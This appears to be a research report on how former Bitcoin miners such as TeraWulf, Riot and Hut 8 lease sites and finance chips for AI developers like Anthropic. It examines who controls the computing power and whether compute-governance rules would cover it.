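Bitdeer, based in Singapore, has plenty of power but few GPUs. According to ChainCatcher, it has 662 MW of North American power suitable for AI, nearly as much as Childress. At the end of 2025 it had even fewer GPUs than HIVE, and its GPU cloud mainly serves customers in the Asia-Pacific region. Its founder, Jihan Wu, who also co-founded the mining-machine maker Bitmain, controls most of the votes. In May 2026 ChainCatcher ranked Bitdeer first among the miners that had not yet signed a large AI contract, because it already knew how to run a GPU cloud. The same analysis recommends the shares, so its view of the company's prospects may be generous. If Bitdeer leases out its American sites, it will be a landlord there, like Core Scientific. To own GPUs on IREN's scale, it would have to raise billions of dollars for chips.

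Northern Data, a German company, came closest of the three to frontier scale. In late 2025 it owned a little over 22,000 H100 and H200 GPUs, which do arithmetic at the same speed, and rented them out through a cloud business aimed largely at European customers who want their data kept in Europe. The fleet was only about 60% of the 37,000 mark and was spread over several data centers. With all of the chips working together, reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about five months at 16-bit precision and could have taken less than three at 8-bit, but no single site had enough chips to do it that fast.

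Tether, the company behind the largest dollar-linked cryptocurrency, held a majority of Northern Data's shares and had financed much of its GPU fleet. In November 2025 the American video platform Rumble agreed to acquire Northern Data with Tether's support. A regulator tracing control of those GPUs would have had to go from a German cloud company to a cryptocurrency issuer and then to a video platform, none of which would be on a list of leading AI developers.

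## TeraWulf's Lake Mariner: one site divided among several companies

At Childress, IREN owns the site and the chips and runs the chips itself. At Lake Mariner in New York State, where TeraWulf mined Bitcoin on the grounds of a former coal plant, the buildings' owner, their tenant, the chips' owner and the user are separate companies. Anthropic uses the new AI buildings, but TeraWulf rents them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that had only $66 million of revenue in 2024. If any company at Lake Mariner is a new operator of frontier-scale computing, it is more likely to be Fluidstack than TeraWulf.

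### Seven companies at one site

TeraWulf owns the buildings at Lake Mariner but rents the ground under them. According to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), Somerset Operating Company owns about 621 acres there and leases 43.5 of them to TeraWulf Brookings. TeraWulf Brookings subleases those 43.5 acres to Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, which leases the AI buildings to Fluidstack.

| Company | Role at Lake Mariner | Terms |
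|---|---|---|
| Somerset Operating Company | Owns the land | Leases part of it to TeraWulf |
| TeraWulf | Owns the AI buildings | Has to finish them before rent starts |
| Fluidstack | Rents the buildings | 10 years, with options for 10 more |
| AI XPV Platform | Owns the chips | Leases them to Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Uses the chips | Five-year lease |
| Google | Supports Fluidstack's rent | From the start of each building's lease |
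| Broadcom | Supports most of the debt on the chips | Up to a reported $29 billion |

Anthropic pays AI XPV Platform for the chips and pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and operating the equipment. Anthropic's chip lease is half as long as Fluidstack's lease on the buildings, so Fluidstack may need new chips or a new customer about halfway through its own lease.

### AI XPV Platform, the chip owner

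The chips are TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform on 9 June 2026, with the investment firm Apollo and Blackstone's credit and insurance business as its first large investors. Broadcom wants the platform to support more than 20 GW of its custom chips by the end of 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first $35 billion is for more than 1 GW of Anthropic's computing at sites run by Fluidstack. Large banks are also taking part, according to *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), a notice from Apollo's lawyers, Latham & Watkins.

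Broadcom's announcement does not identify the legal owner of the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform as a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction. The company borrows money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt with interest. A chart in the same article calls the borrower "AI Hardware XPV", so the legal owner's name may differ from the one in Epoch AI's database.

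Investors have committed $34.5 billion in three parts:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors in the last part get their money back only after the others. They rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors for that risk. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

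AI XPV Platform has little control over the chips while Anthropic keeps paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then has to cover what is still owed on the first two parts of the debt, up to its limit. Broadcom would therefore have a large say in who used the chips next. A buyer would also need somewhere to run the chips and people who know how to program TPUs, which rules out many companies.

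Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centers and rent out time on them, so any rule that covered Google also covered the TPUs. But *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Google has begun selling them to other companies. A regime that tracks chips by owner would now trace those at Lake Mariner to AI XPV Platform, a finance vehicle that is neither a large cloud company nor an AI developer.

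### How much is running

Epoch AI raised its estimates for Anthropic's part of the campus fivefold on 31 October 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 42 MW | 210 MW |
| TPUs (version 7) | 25,100 | 125,600 |
| H100-equivalents | 59,000 | 293,000 |
| Capital cost | $1.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

The new figures were probably a few weeks early. The 168 MW increase is the full capacity of CB-4, the second of three buildings for Fluidstack. But Griffin (2026), in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that only two of the building's four halls had live equipment at the time. TeraWulf expected rent from those two to begin shortly and the other two to come online by the end of the year. If the halls are the same size, Anthropic had about 126 MW and 176,000 H100-equivalents there in early November, 40% less than Epoch AI's estimate. That could still perform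 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days, at 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) describes a satellite image from 23 July. The first building looked complete, the second was still getting backup generators, and the third had a finished shell and about half its rooftop coolers. Epoch AI dates the first building's opening to May, but Fluidstack's lease on it began on 13 July. Anthropic may have been running chips there before the lease began, or Epoch AI's date may be two months too early in this case too.

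The chips were not visible in the image, so Epoch AI calculated their number from the power, at 1.67 kilowatts per TPU. It must have taken the names of the chips' owner and user from documents or reporting.

The third building, CB-5, should add 168 MW by the end of March 2027. TeraWulf (2025) originally expected it to start operating in the second half of 2026. If all three buildings used the same chips, they would hold about 527,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026. TeraWulf was also earning rent on about 60 MW outside these buildings in the third quarter, presumably from other tenants.

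### What Google promised and what it gets

Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner are worth $6.7 billion over ten years, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. That averages $670 million a year, ten times Fluidstack's revenue in 2024. Lenders would have had little reason to lend billions of dollars on Fluidstack's promise alone, so Google agreed to support $3.2 billion of its lease obligations.

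Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. As of TeraWulf's November call, Google's support seems to have been in force for only the 42 MW building.

The form of agreement in TeraWulf's filing covers the first two buildings. If Fluidstack misses its rent beyond the allowed time or becomes insolvent, TeraWulf's subsidiary has to notify Google, which then has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do:

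- Google can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease as tenant.
- It can let the lease end and pay a termination fee, which goes toward the project's debt. In return it gets a share of the TeraWulf subsidiary that owns the building, equal to the fee divided by the project's total cost.
- If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can pay the rent for the time being and put off the choice.

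Google can leave by paying the termination fee only after the first six years, or if the equipment in the building can use less than half of an agreed amount of power. If Fluidstack failed in 2028 with the halls full of TPUs, Google would eventually have to become the tenant.

Google would then control a building full of computing used by Anthropic, a competitor in building AI models. The agreement requires Google to offer continued access, on commercially reasonable terms for up to 12 months, to any Fluidstack customer that needs at least 200 MW, which probably includes Anthropic. After that, Anthropic would need a new agreement with Google or another site for its chips.

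Most of Google's rights begin only when Fluidstack defaults. While Fluidstack pays, the backstop doesn't let Google decide what runs on the chips, so it would be wrong to count Lake Mariner as a Google data center. In August 2025 TeraWulf's subsidiary also signed similar agreements with unnamed companies that provide equipment for the site. These companies can fix some of Fluidstack's defaults and sometimes take over its leases.

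In return for its support, Google received warrants to buy TeraWulf shares at one cent each. They cover about 41 million shares for the first two buildings and 32.5 million for the third, together about 14% of the company. The warrants for the first two buildings carry no votes until Google turns them into shares, which it must do by August 2030. Google also pledged those warrants to the construction lenders until its support takes effect.

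A 14% stake would give Google some influence over TeraWulf, but TeraWulf has no control over the TPUs. Google gains more directly from selling TPUs that would otherwise have had nowhere to go. *Questa startup che aiuta Google a sfidare Nvidia ora vale 18 miliardi* (Martin, 2026) calls Fluidstack the key to Google's strategy for challenging Nvidia. Google's support for Fluidstack therefore resembles Nvidia's for CoreWeave.

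These terms are public because TeraWulf is a listed company. The agreement's confidentiality provisions cover even its existence, and Fluidstack and AI XPV Platform are private companies. If Fluidstack had rented from a private landlord, a regulator would probably have had to demand the contract to learn that Google could become the tenant.

### From gamers' graphics cards to 1.4 GW

张 (2026), in *包养式融资”，估值1200亿*, a Chinese profile of Fluidstack, reports that two Oxford students, Gary Wu and Jamie Cox, founded the company in 2017. They rented out idle graphics cards belonging to gamers and small labs, but many researchers tried the service and left. César Maklary, a former Formula 1 engineer, joined in 2020. The founders then began renting whole groups of GPUs from businesses and universities and reselling the time to AI companies. They also wrote software to manage the machines.

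Fluidstack's revenue rose from $1.8 million in 2022 to $30 million in 2023 and $66.2 million in 2024. Its customers included the model developers Mistral AI, Character.ai and Poolside, and its best-known project was a 2,500-GPU cluster for Poolside. Lake Mariner was a far larger project, technically and financially.

The customer that changed Fluidstack's scale was Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of spending on data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. It said they would support research and development at the frontier, so Anthropic does not seem to want them only for serving users. Epoch AI lists five projects where Fluidstack rents capacity for Anthropic:

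| Project | Developer | Contracted IT power | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

These are contracted figures, and most of the capacity was probably not running in November 2026. TeraWulf is Fluidstack's partner at Abernathy, in Texas, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. Former miners are therefore involved in 998 of the 1,428 MW, or 70%. If Anthropic filled all five sites with the same TPUs, the sites would together hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 had in November.

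In July 2026, Fluidstack raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion in a round led by the investment fund Situational Awareness, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). By September it had raised another $1.5 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, in a round led by Jane Street, the trading firm that committed $6 billion to CoreWeave's cloud.

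Fluidstack depends heavily on Anthropic, which accounts for much of its expected 2026 revenue of $660 million, according to 虎嗅网's *Fluidstack 60天内估值翻2.4倍至180亿美元，Jane Street领投15亿美元融资* (2026). That total is slightly less than the average annual rent for Lake Mariner alone. Fluidstack also names Nvidia and Meta on its website but doesn't describe what it does for them.

### Barber Lake

Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas has nearly the same arrangement. A Cipher project company borrows to build the data center, Fluidstack rents it for Anthropic, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments. If the site used the same chips as Lake Mariner, its 207 MW would power the equivalent of about 289,000 H100s.

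The biggest difference is the length of Fluidstack's commitment. Fluidstack can leave Lake Mariner after ten years, but Cipher has extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years, which raises its value to $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). The rents are similar. Barber Lake's is about $2.2 million per megawatt a year, and Lake Mariner's would be about $2.1 million per megawatt a year over 20 years if Fluidstack used both of its extension options. Cipher has a firmer commitment for the second decade, though it depends on Fluidstack's ability to pay or the support behind the lease.

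Barber Lake is also further behind. Cipher's first AI rent came from another site, Black Pearl, in the third quarter of 2026. In early November, several halls at both sites still had to come online by the end of the year.

Google also holds warrants in Cipher. Cipher recorded $127.2 million in non-cash gains on them in the third quarter, according to Reiner (2026), in *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain*. Without those gains, Cipher's $31.6 million profit would have been a loss.

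### Is the tenant the new operator?

Fluidstack has a stronger claim than TeraWulf or Cipher. Each miner has a few buildings, while Fluidstack has contracts for five large sites and has staff or contractors who install and operate the equipment. It can also move into new sites without waiting for any one landlord.

But Fluidstack does not control the computing at Lake Mariner the way CoreWeave does at Helios. It can't move Anthropic's TPUs to another customer, because AI XPV Platform owns them and leases them directly to Anthropic. TeraWulf's filing describes Fluidstack's services for its largest customers as "colocation and managed services". "Managed services" could mean assigning jobs to chips, but more likely means keeping the machines working. Anthropic already had extensive experience with TPUs, as Patel and colleagues noted in 2025, and would probably want to schedule its own training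 runs.

Fluidstack is therefore more like a second landlord with technical staff than a full cloud operator. It can probably see which machines are running and could shut them down, but it doesn't choose the model. Rules aimed at the largest AI companies would still cover this computing through Anthropic, which belongs on any list of leading developers.

That could change when Anthropic's chip lease ends. If Anthropic left and Fluidstack kept the buildings, Fluidstack could buy chips or find another customer that has its own. A building the size of CB-4, filled with today's TPUs, would have more than six times the capacity a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A list of major operators based on 2024 revenue would have left Fluidstack out. As with CoreWeave, the contracts were an earlier warning sign, since Fluidstack had promised TeraWulf about 100 times its own 2024 revenue.

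Fluidstack's position is not secure, however. TeraWulf has leased its planned Justified campus in Kentucky directly to Anthropic, without Fluidstack, for 20 years and about $19 billion. According to Griffin, Google will support Anthropic's rent there until Anthropic's credit rating is high enough that it no longer needs the help. TeraWulf aims to deliver the buildings between late 2027 and mid-2028. Fluidstack is also learning to build without former miners. It is developing its own sites through joint ventures and wants to build 250 MW data centers in six months.

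## Hut 8 and Riot: sites leased for frontier AI developers

Anthropic uses Lake Mariner through Fluidstack, but AI developers have also begun to rent directly from former miners, with no cloud company in between. Hut 8 leased its first large AI site to Fluidstack in December 2025. A year later it leased another directly to a developer of frontier models. Riot mines Bitcoin at two large sites in Texas and has leased about 1,100 MW of IT power there to Anthropic. None of this capacity was running in November 2026.

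The last column of the table divides each contract's value by its length and its IT power.

| Site | Tenant | IT power | Term | Contract value | Average yearly rent per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend (Hut 8) | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 245 MW | 15 years | $7 billion | $1.9 million |
| Beacon Point (Hut 8) | Unnamed | 704 MW | 15 years | $19.6 billion | $1.9 million |
| Undisclosed site (Hut 8) | Unnamed frontier developer | about 145 MW (estimate) | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.8 million |
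| Rockdale (Riot) | Anthropic | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
| Corsicana (Riot) | Anthropic | 910 MW | 15 years | $28 billion | $2.1 million |

### Hut 8's two large developments

In 2025, before it signed any of these leases, Hut 8 transferred nearly all of its mining machines to American Bitcoin, its majority-owned subsidiary, and kept the land and grid connections. American Bitcoin then paid Hut 8 to house the machines, so Hut 8 became a landlord to its own mining business and could ask it to leave.

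River Bend, in Louisiana, was the first large development. Google backs Fluidstack's rent for the full 15 years, and Hut 8 brought in companies including J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and the engineering firm Jacobs to finance and build the site, according to EconoTimes.

Beacon Point, a 1 GW campus in Texas, is the second large development Hut 8 has financed. 中财网's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026) reports that an existing customer signed a second lease there in July 2026, for 352 MW of IT power and $9.8 billion. The lease doubled the customer's total and filled the campus. The customer signed after Hut 8 had redesigned the first data hall around Nvidia's equipment, which raised its capacity by 57% on the same land and power. The first halls of the second phase are due from the second quarter of 2028.

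Neither River Bend nor Beacon Point was earning rent in early November 2026. Both seem to be new sites rather than converted mines. According to Glitchwire, Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, said the company found Beacon Point through a "power-first approach", meaning it looked for electricity first and a tenant afterwards. Hut 8 is therefore using what it learned about finding power as a miner.

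In July, Hut 8 described its customers as investment-grade, meaning credit agencies consider them unlikely to default. Fluidstack is a young private company that needed Google's support to rent River Bend, so the description probably counts the backer's credit rating. The customer at Beacon Point could therefore be a hyperscaler or a smaller company backed by one. The difference matters for a targeted regime because 704 MW at the density of Helios would hold about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

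### The lease of 1 December 2026

Hut 8 (2026) announced its fourth large AI lease on 1 December, with "a developer of frontier AI models". The tenant pays nearly all running costs on top of the rent, which rises by 3% a year. Hut 8 expects to earn an average of $400 million a year from the site after the few costs it covers itself. Two 10-year renewals could raise the contract's value to $21.3 billion, but the tenant has committed only to the first 18 years.

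This lease does seem to involve a mine. It uses about 200 MW of grid power that is already connected and switched on. According to *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a machine-written summary from secwatch.observer, the same filing covers new terms for American Bitcoin and a notice to remove machines that use about 200 MW.

The 200 MW is grid power, so the computers will get less. Hut 8's earlier contracts covered 949 MW of IT power on 1,330 MW of grid power, or 71%. At a similar ratio, the new site would have roughly 145 MW of IT power. With chips about as efficient as those at Helios, that would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 186,000 needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision. A single mid-sized mine could therefore support a training run about as large as the largest of 2026.

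The tenant is paying a lot for power that is ready. Rent averages about $2.8 million a year per megawatt of IT power, compared with $1.9 million at River Bend. Part of the gap comes from the longer lease, because rent that rises every year averages more over 18 years than over 15. But if River Bend's rent also rises by 3% a year, the first year at the new site would still cost nearly 40% more per megawatt. However, the estimate of IT power may be too low. If the computers got 180 of the 200 MW, the average would be $2.2 million, and much of the premium would disappear.

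Hut 8 rents River Bend to Fluidstack, which serves Anthropic, but it leases the new site directly to the developer. If that tenant does develop frontier models, rules aimed at the largest AI companies would probably already cover it.

### Riot at Rockdale

Riot's first AI tenant was the chip company AMD. Riot bought the land under its Rockdale mine and then leased AMD 25 MW there, expandable to 200 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on Rockdale Land Acquisition*, a notice from Riot's lawyers. AMD later doubled its capacity to 50 MW, with part of the addition due in November 2026 and the rest in May 2027.

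The much larger lease came on 10 August 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* gives the terms as 191 MW of IT power until June 2048, with two optional five-year extensions. Riot is due to deliver 96 MW in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. The first 96 MW would support about 116,000 H100-equivalents at Helios's density, three times the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision.

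The press has sometimes confused this lease with a purchase of computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms* describes Riot as turning its mine into "rented compute for AI". But Riot's lawyers describe the deal as a data center lease, and the rent is far too low to include chips. Anthropic will pay about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, while Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million for computing on IREN's own GPUs. Riot is a landlord in this deal, so the deal alone doesn't justify listing it as a cloud operator.

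### Riot at Corsicana

Riot switched on its substation at Corsicana in April 2024 and had four mining buildings running by the end of that year. In January 2025 it stopped expanding the mine to see whether the site would suit AI. In October 2026 it leased 332 of its 858 acres there to Anthropic, according to the data center directory Baxtel.

Under the lease, Riot prepares powered pads, which are plots of ground supplied with electricity, and the infrastructure around them. Anthropic owns, installs and runs the modular computing equipment. Riot is therefore only the site owner. Anthropic fills the other roles, though Anthropic could still finance the chips through a separate company, as at Lake Mariner.

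A rule that covered only the largest cloud companies would miss Corsicana, because no cloud company is involved there. A rule that also covered leading AI developers would reach the site through Anthropic, but a regulator would depend mostly on what Anthropic reported, because no cloud operator would have its own records of who ran which jobs. Riot could check the site's electricity use, but it would probably know less about the equipment there than Core Scientific knows about CoreWeave's, because Core Scientific looks after the cooling in CoreWeave's halls.

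Delivery comes in three phases, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), an AI-assisted article based on Riot's announcement:

- 400 MW in September 2027
- 200 MW in January 2028
- 310 MW in July 2028

Rent on each phase starts within 60 days of Riot handing over the powered pads. Anthropic then owes rent on the phase's full capacity, however much it uses, so it has a strong reason to have its modules ready.

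According to Baxtel, Riot plans to shut the mine down gradually from 2027, as the later phases take over its power. The mine has about 400 MW of the 1 GW that Riot Platforms' *Corsicana* describes as fully approved. The first phase will therefore probably rely on power that Riot has permission to draw but does not yet use. That makes it more exposed to delays than Hut 8's new site, where the power is already live. *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026) names a possible Texas moratorium on data centers as one risk to Riot's construction schedule.

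### Paying for Corsicana

Riot estimates that construction will cost $6 million per megawatt, or about $5.5 billion. It plans to put in $2 million per megawatt, about $1.8 billion, and borrow the other $3.6 billion or so through project loans, which give lenders a claim only on the project. Riot had not secured these loans when it announced the lease. If it can't get them, Anthropic has to pay that part of the cost and gets the money back as credits against its rent.

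A failed loan therefore might not stop the project, but it would raise Anthropic's costs at a bad time. At Khan's figure of $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, equipment for the whole site would cost $27 billion to $36 billion, about as much as 15 years' rent.

Riot's own share will also be hard to fund. At the end of September 2026 it had $950 million in cash and bitcoin, about half of what it needs for Corsicana. In the first nine months of the year it sold 20,264 bitcoin for about $1.5 billion, mostly to pay for data centers, and it had 2,418 left. Mining is unlikely to make up the difference. Including depreciation, each coin cost Riot $78,805 to produce in the third quarter, 11% more than it was worth. Base rent from data centers was $7.7 million that quarter.

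If Riot can get the Corsicana site built, rent would average $1.8 billion a year, and Riot expects to keep about 99% of it after operating costs. That would repay the full cost of construction in about three years. Corsicana's rent per megawatt is slightly higher than River Bend's, although Riot has far less to build. River Bend's project debt alone is about $13 million per megawatt, more than twice Corsicana's construction cost per megawatt. The tenant at Corsicana is evidently paying mainly for the grid connection, which supports the idea that the connection is the most valuable part of a mine.

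### Is 910 MW total power or IT power?

Moadel reports that the lease covers 910 MW of "critical information technology (IT) capacity", and 品傳媒 uses the same term. With a 1 GW connection, that would leave only 90 MW for cooling and electrical losses, an overhead of about 10% on top of what the computers use. Epoch AI normally assumes 40% overhead for sites not run by hyperscalers.

The earlier plan for the site left more power for cooling and conversion. In spring 2026, Riot expected to fit 756 MW on the campus, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The new lease has 20% more capacity on what seems to be the same connection. Google's best sites lose only about 5% to cooling and conversion, so keeping losses to 10% is possible with efficient liquid cooling. That would be harder on a hot Texas afternoon, and Anthropic might have to run some of its chips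 more slowly then.

The table shows what the finished campus could hold under each reading. The lower estimates use the density of Helios, and the higher ones use the density of the TPUs at Lake Mariner.

| Reading | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 910 MW is IT power | 910 MW | 1.10–1.27 million |
| 910 MW is total power | 650 MW | 0.79–0.91 million |

Either way, Corsicana would have been among the five largest AI sites in the world in November 2026, but it won't be finished until July 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. Chips delivered in 2028 will be more efficient than today's, so both estimates are probably too low.

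The first phase, which matters sooner, would hold about 485,000 to 558,000 H100-equivalents at 400 MW of IT power. In 90 days at 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 2.6 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times the size of the largest runs of 2026. The site was mining Bitcoin when Anthropic signed the lease.

### How the tenants became public

Riot did not name Anthropic when it announced either lease. In August its chief executive, Jason Les, called the Rockdale tenant "one of the world's leading frontier AI labs", according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call*. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the tenant from unnamed sources within about two days.

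Riot itself identified the Corsicana tenant as Anthropic PBC in its quarterly filing, Baxtel reported on 10 November, citing Bitcoin Magazine. Riot had disclosed a nonbinding letter of intent on 10 August and announced the signed lease on 4 November, both times without naming the tenant. The lease announcement did describe the tenant as the same lab that had leased Rockdale, so a careful reader could have identified it without the filing.

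Hut 8's 1 December announcement withheld the tenant's name and the site's location. Both companies have a reason to tell investors that a tenant is important. Riot's shares rose about 20% in early trading after the Corsicana announcement. A phrase such as "leading frontier AI lab" gives the companies most of that benefit without revealing a developer's plans to its competitors, but it is much less useful to a regulator, who would need to know which lab it refers to.

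Hut 8 put its contracted AI leases at $35.4 billion after the new deal, but EconoTimes points out that the $26.6 billion in its November filing plus $7.2 billion makes only $33.8 billion. The grid power figures do add up, so capacity may be a better guide than contract value for outsiders tracking the company.

### What permits and satellite images would add

Permits can reveal planned construction before a company has signed a tenant. In May 2026, five months before Anthropic signed its lease, Riot filed plans with the state of Texas for a two-story core and shell at Corsicana, meaning a building with a finished exterior that the tenant fits out. The plans showed that Riot was preparing for AI, but they did not identify the user. The October lease is for powered pads and modules rather than the campus of large halls that the plans implied.

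Modules may also make satellite images less useful as an early warning. A conventional hall takes many months to build, and analysts can count its rooftop coolers before the computers are running. At Corsicana, images taken in 2027 should show Riot's pads and electrical equipment, but Anthropic could bring in the modules late. Analysts would then have to work out how much cooling each module provides to estimate its IT power.

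Still, Anthropic's link to the Corsicana site was public about ten months before the first delivery, and the site's location, size and schedule are also public. A regulator with no special powers could prepare for that site.

Hut 8's new site leaves much less time to identify the tenant, because the company aims to finish it by mid-2027. A plausible guess for the location is Vega, Hut 8's 205 MW liquid-cooled mine, because its size matches both the lease and the removal notice, but the power could also come from several smaller mines. Satellite images could test this guess over the winter, since a site being converted should show new cooling equipment and backup generators. Confirming the site would not identify the tenant, but Hut 8's annual report, due in early 2027, might. If it doesn't, the developer could be running chips there before the public learns its name.

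## Who controls the computing power, and what could change that

Most former miners, like Riot and Hut 8, house chips owned by other companies. The table compares the main cases by IT power, and its last column includes capacity that is already running. Abilene was never a mine and is included for comparison.

| Case | Site owner | Chip owner | Cloud operator | AI developer | Running in 2026 | Contracted |
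|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, CoreWeave contract | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | OpenAI likely at Denton, unconfirmed elsewhere | 485 MW (September) | 590 MW |
| Core Scientific, newer leases | Core Scientific | Not disclosed | AMD's customers and an unnamed cloud company | Unknown | None (November) | 529 MW |
| Helios | Galaxy | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI | 132 MW (September, estimate) | 528 MW (planned) |
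| IREN, all sites | IREN | IREN | IREN | Microsoft or its customers, Nvidia, smaller developers | 93 MW (September) | 350–400 MW (estimate) |
| Lake Mariner, newer buildings | TeraWulf | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack, in part | Anthropic | 126 MW (November, estimate) | 378 MW |
| Lake Mariner, older buildings | TeraWulf | Core42 | Core42 | Probably G42 | 58 MW (September, estimate) | 58 MW |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | Unclear | Fluidstack, in part | Anthropic | None confirmed | 207 MW |
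| Hut 8, three sites | Hut 8 | Not disclosed | Fluidstack at River Bend | Anthropic at River Bend, others unnamed | None (November) | About 1,090 MW |
| Riot, two sites | Riot | Anthropic or a finance company | None | Anthropic | None (November) | 1,101 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Crusoe and partners, on Lancium's land | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW (November, estimate) | 824 MW |

IREN is the only former miner in the table that clearly owns the chips at its sites. The other cases differ mainly in how many companies stand between the site owner and the AI developer. Riot deals with Anthropic directly, while TeraWulf rents to Fluidstack, which houses a finance company's chips for Anthropic.

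TeraWulf also leases two buildings at Lake Mariner to Core42, a tenant that gets much less attention than Anthropic. Core42 is a subsidiary of G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data as of 4 September 2026, lists the two buildings with about 72,000 H100-equivalents.

### Who decides what runs at each site

Most of the running sites are large enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 37,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. Matching the largest run of 2026 takes about 186,000 at 8-bit. Denton has about 253,000 in Globaia's copy, so it could support either run. Helios's first building and Anthropic's part of Lake Mariner fall slightly short of the larger figure. Core42's buildings and IREN's Horizon 1 could support only the smaller run. Barber Lake, Riot's two sites and Hut 8's two largest would have room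 for both once they are running.

A company that owns neither the site nor the chips often decides what runs on the chips. Microsoft decides at Horizon 1, and Anthropic decides at the sites it uses. CoreWeave's large customers mostly run their own software on its machines. IREN has more say over the chips it rents to smaller customers, but even there it mainly decides who gets how many.

About 0.9 GW was running at the former miners' sites in the table. It divides roughly as follows:

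- Microsoft or Anthropic controls about 176 MW, or 20%.
- OpenAI probably controls the 262 MW at Denton, or 29%.
- CoreWeave's customers control another 355 MW, or 40%, but public sources do not confirm who they are.
- Core42 and IREN's other customers control about 101 MW, or 11%.

Rules that covered both the hyperscalers and the leading AI developers would therefore reach about half of this computing power, assuming OpenAI is the user at Denton. They would probably also reach much of CoreWeave's remaining share, because its best-known customers are hyperscalers or leading AI developers.

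Core42 is the clearest exception already in operation. Its chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days, yet it would not appear on a short list of American cloud companies and leading developers. It is hardly obscure, though, as Globaia's data lists G42 as the likely chip owner at a planned OpenAI site in the Emirates. It is unclear how heavily Core42 uses Lake Mariner, because a drone video from 8 May showed no cooling fans moving at the larger building.

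Future exceptions are harder to judge because Core Scientific and Hut 8 have tenants they haven't named, and AMD will pass its space on to its own customers.

### Hosting a training run and conducting one

A company can host a large training run without being able to conduct one. Hosting takes power, cooling, chips and a fast network. Conducting the run also takes researchers who know which designs work at that scale, software that keeps tens of thousands of chips busy when some fail, and a huge amount of prepared text. Developers also need computing power for experiments before the main run, so renting only what that run requires would not be enough to produce a good model.

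None of the former miners has shown that it can design an AI model. IREN comes closest because it agreed to buy Mirantis for its cluster software, but that software assigns jobs to machines and doesn't help design models.

A tenant can bring the skills the host lacks, as Anthropic does. A less experienced customer could start from a model whose developer has published its parameters and use the rented computing power to train it further. This is still hard to do well, but it takes much less text than training from scratch and can run on a slower network.

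Outside the leading companies, the most likely users of a former miner's computing power are therefore organisations that already train models but are short of chips. Cohere, which rents from IREN, fits that description, and G42 might too. A trading firm or government that has money but no team to train models would take longer to become a serious developer, even if it could rent a whole site immediately.

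### The share of AI computing on former mines

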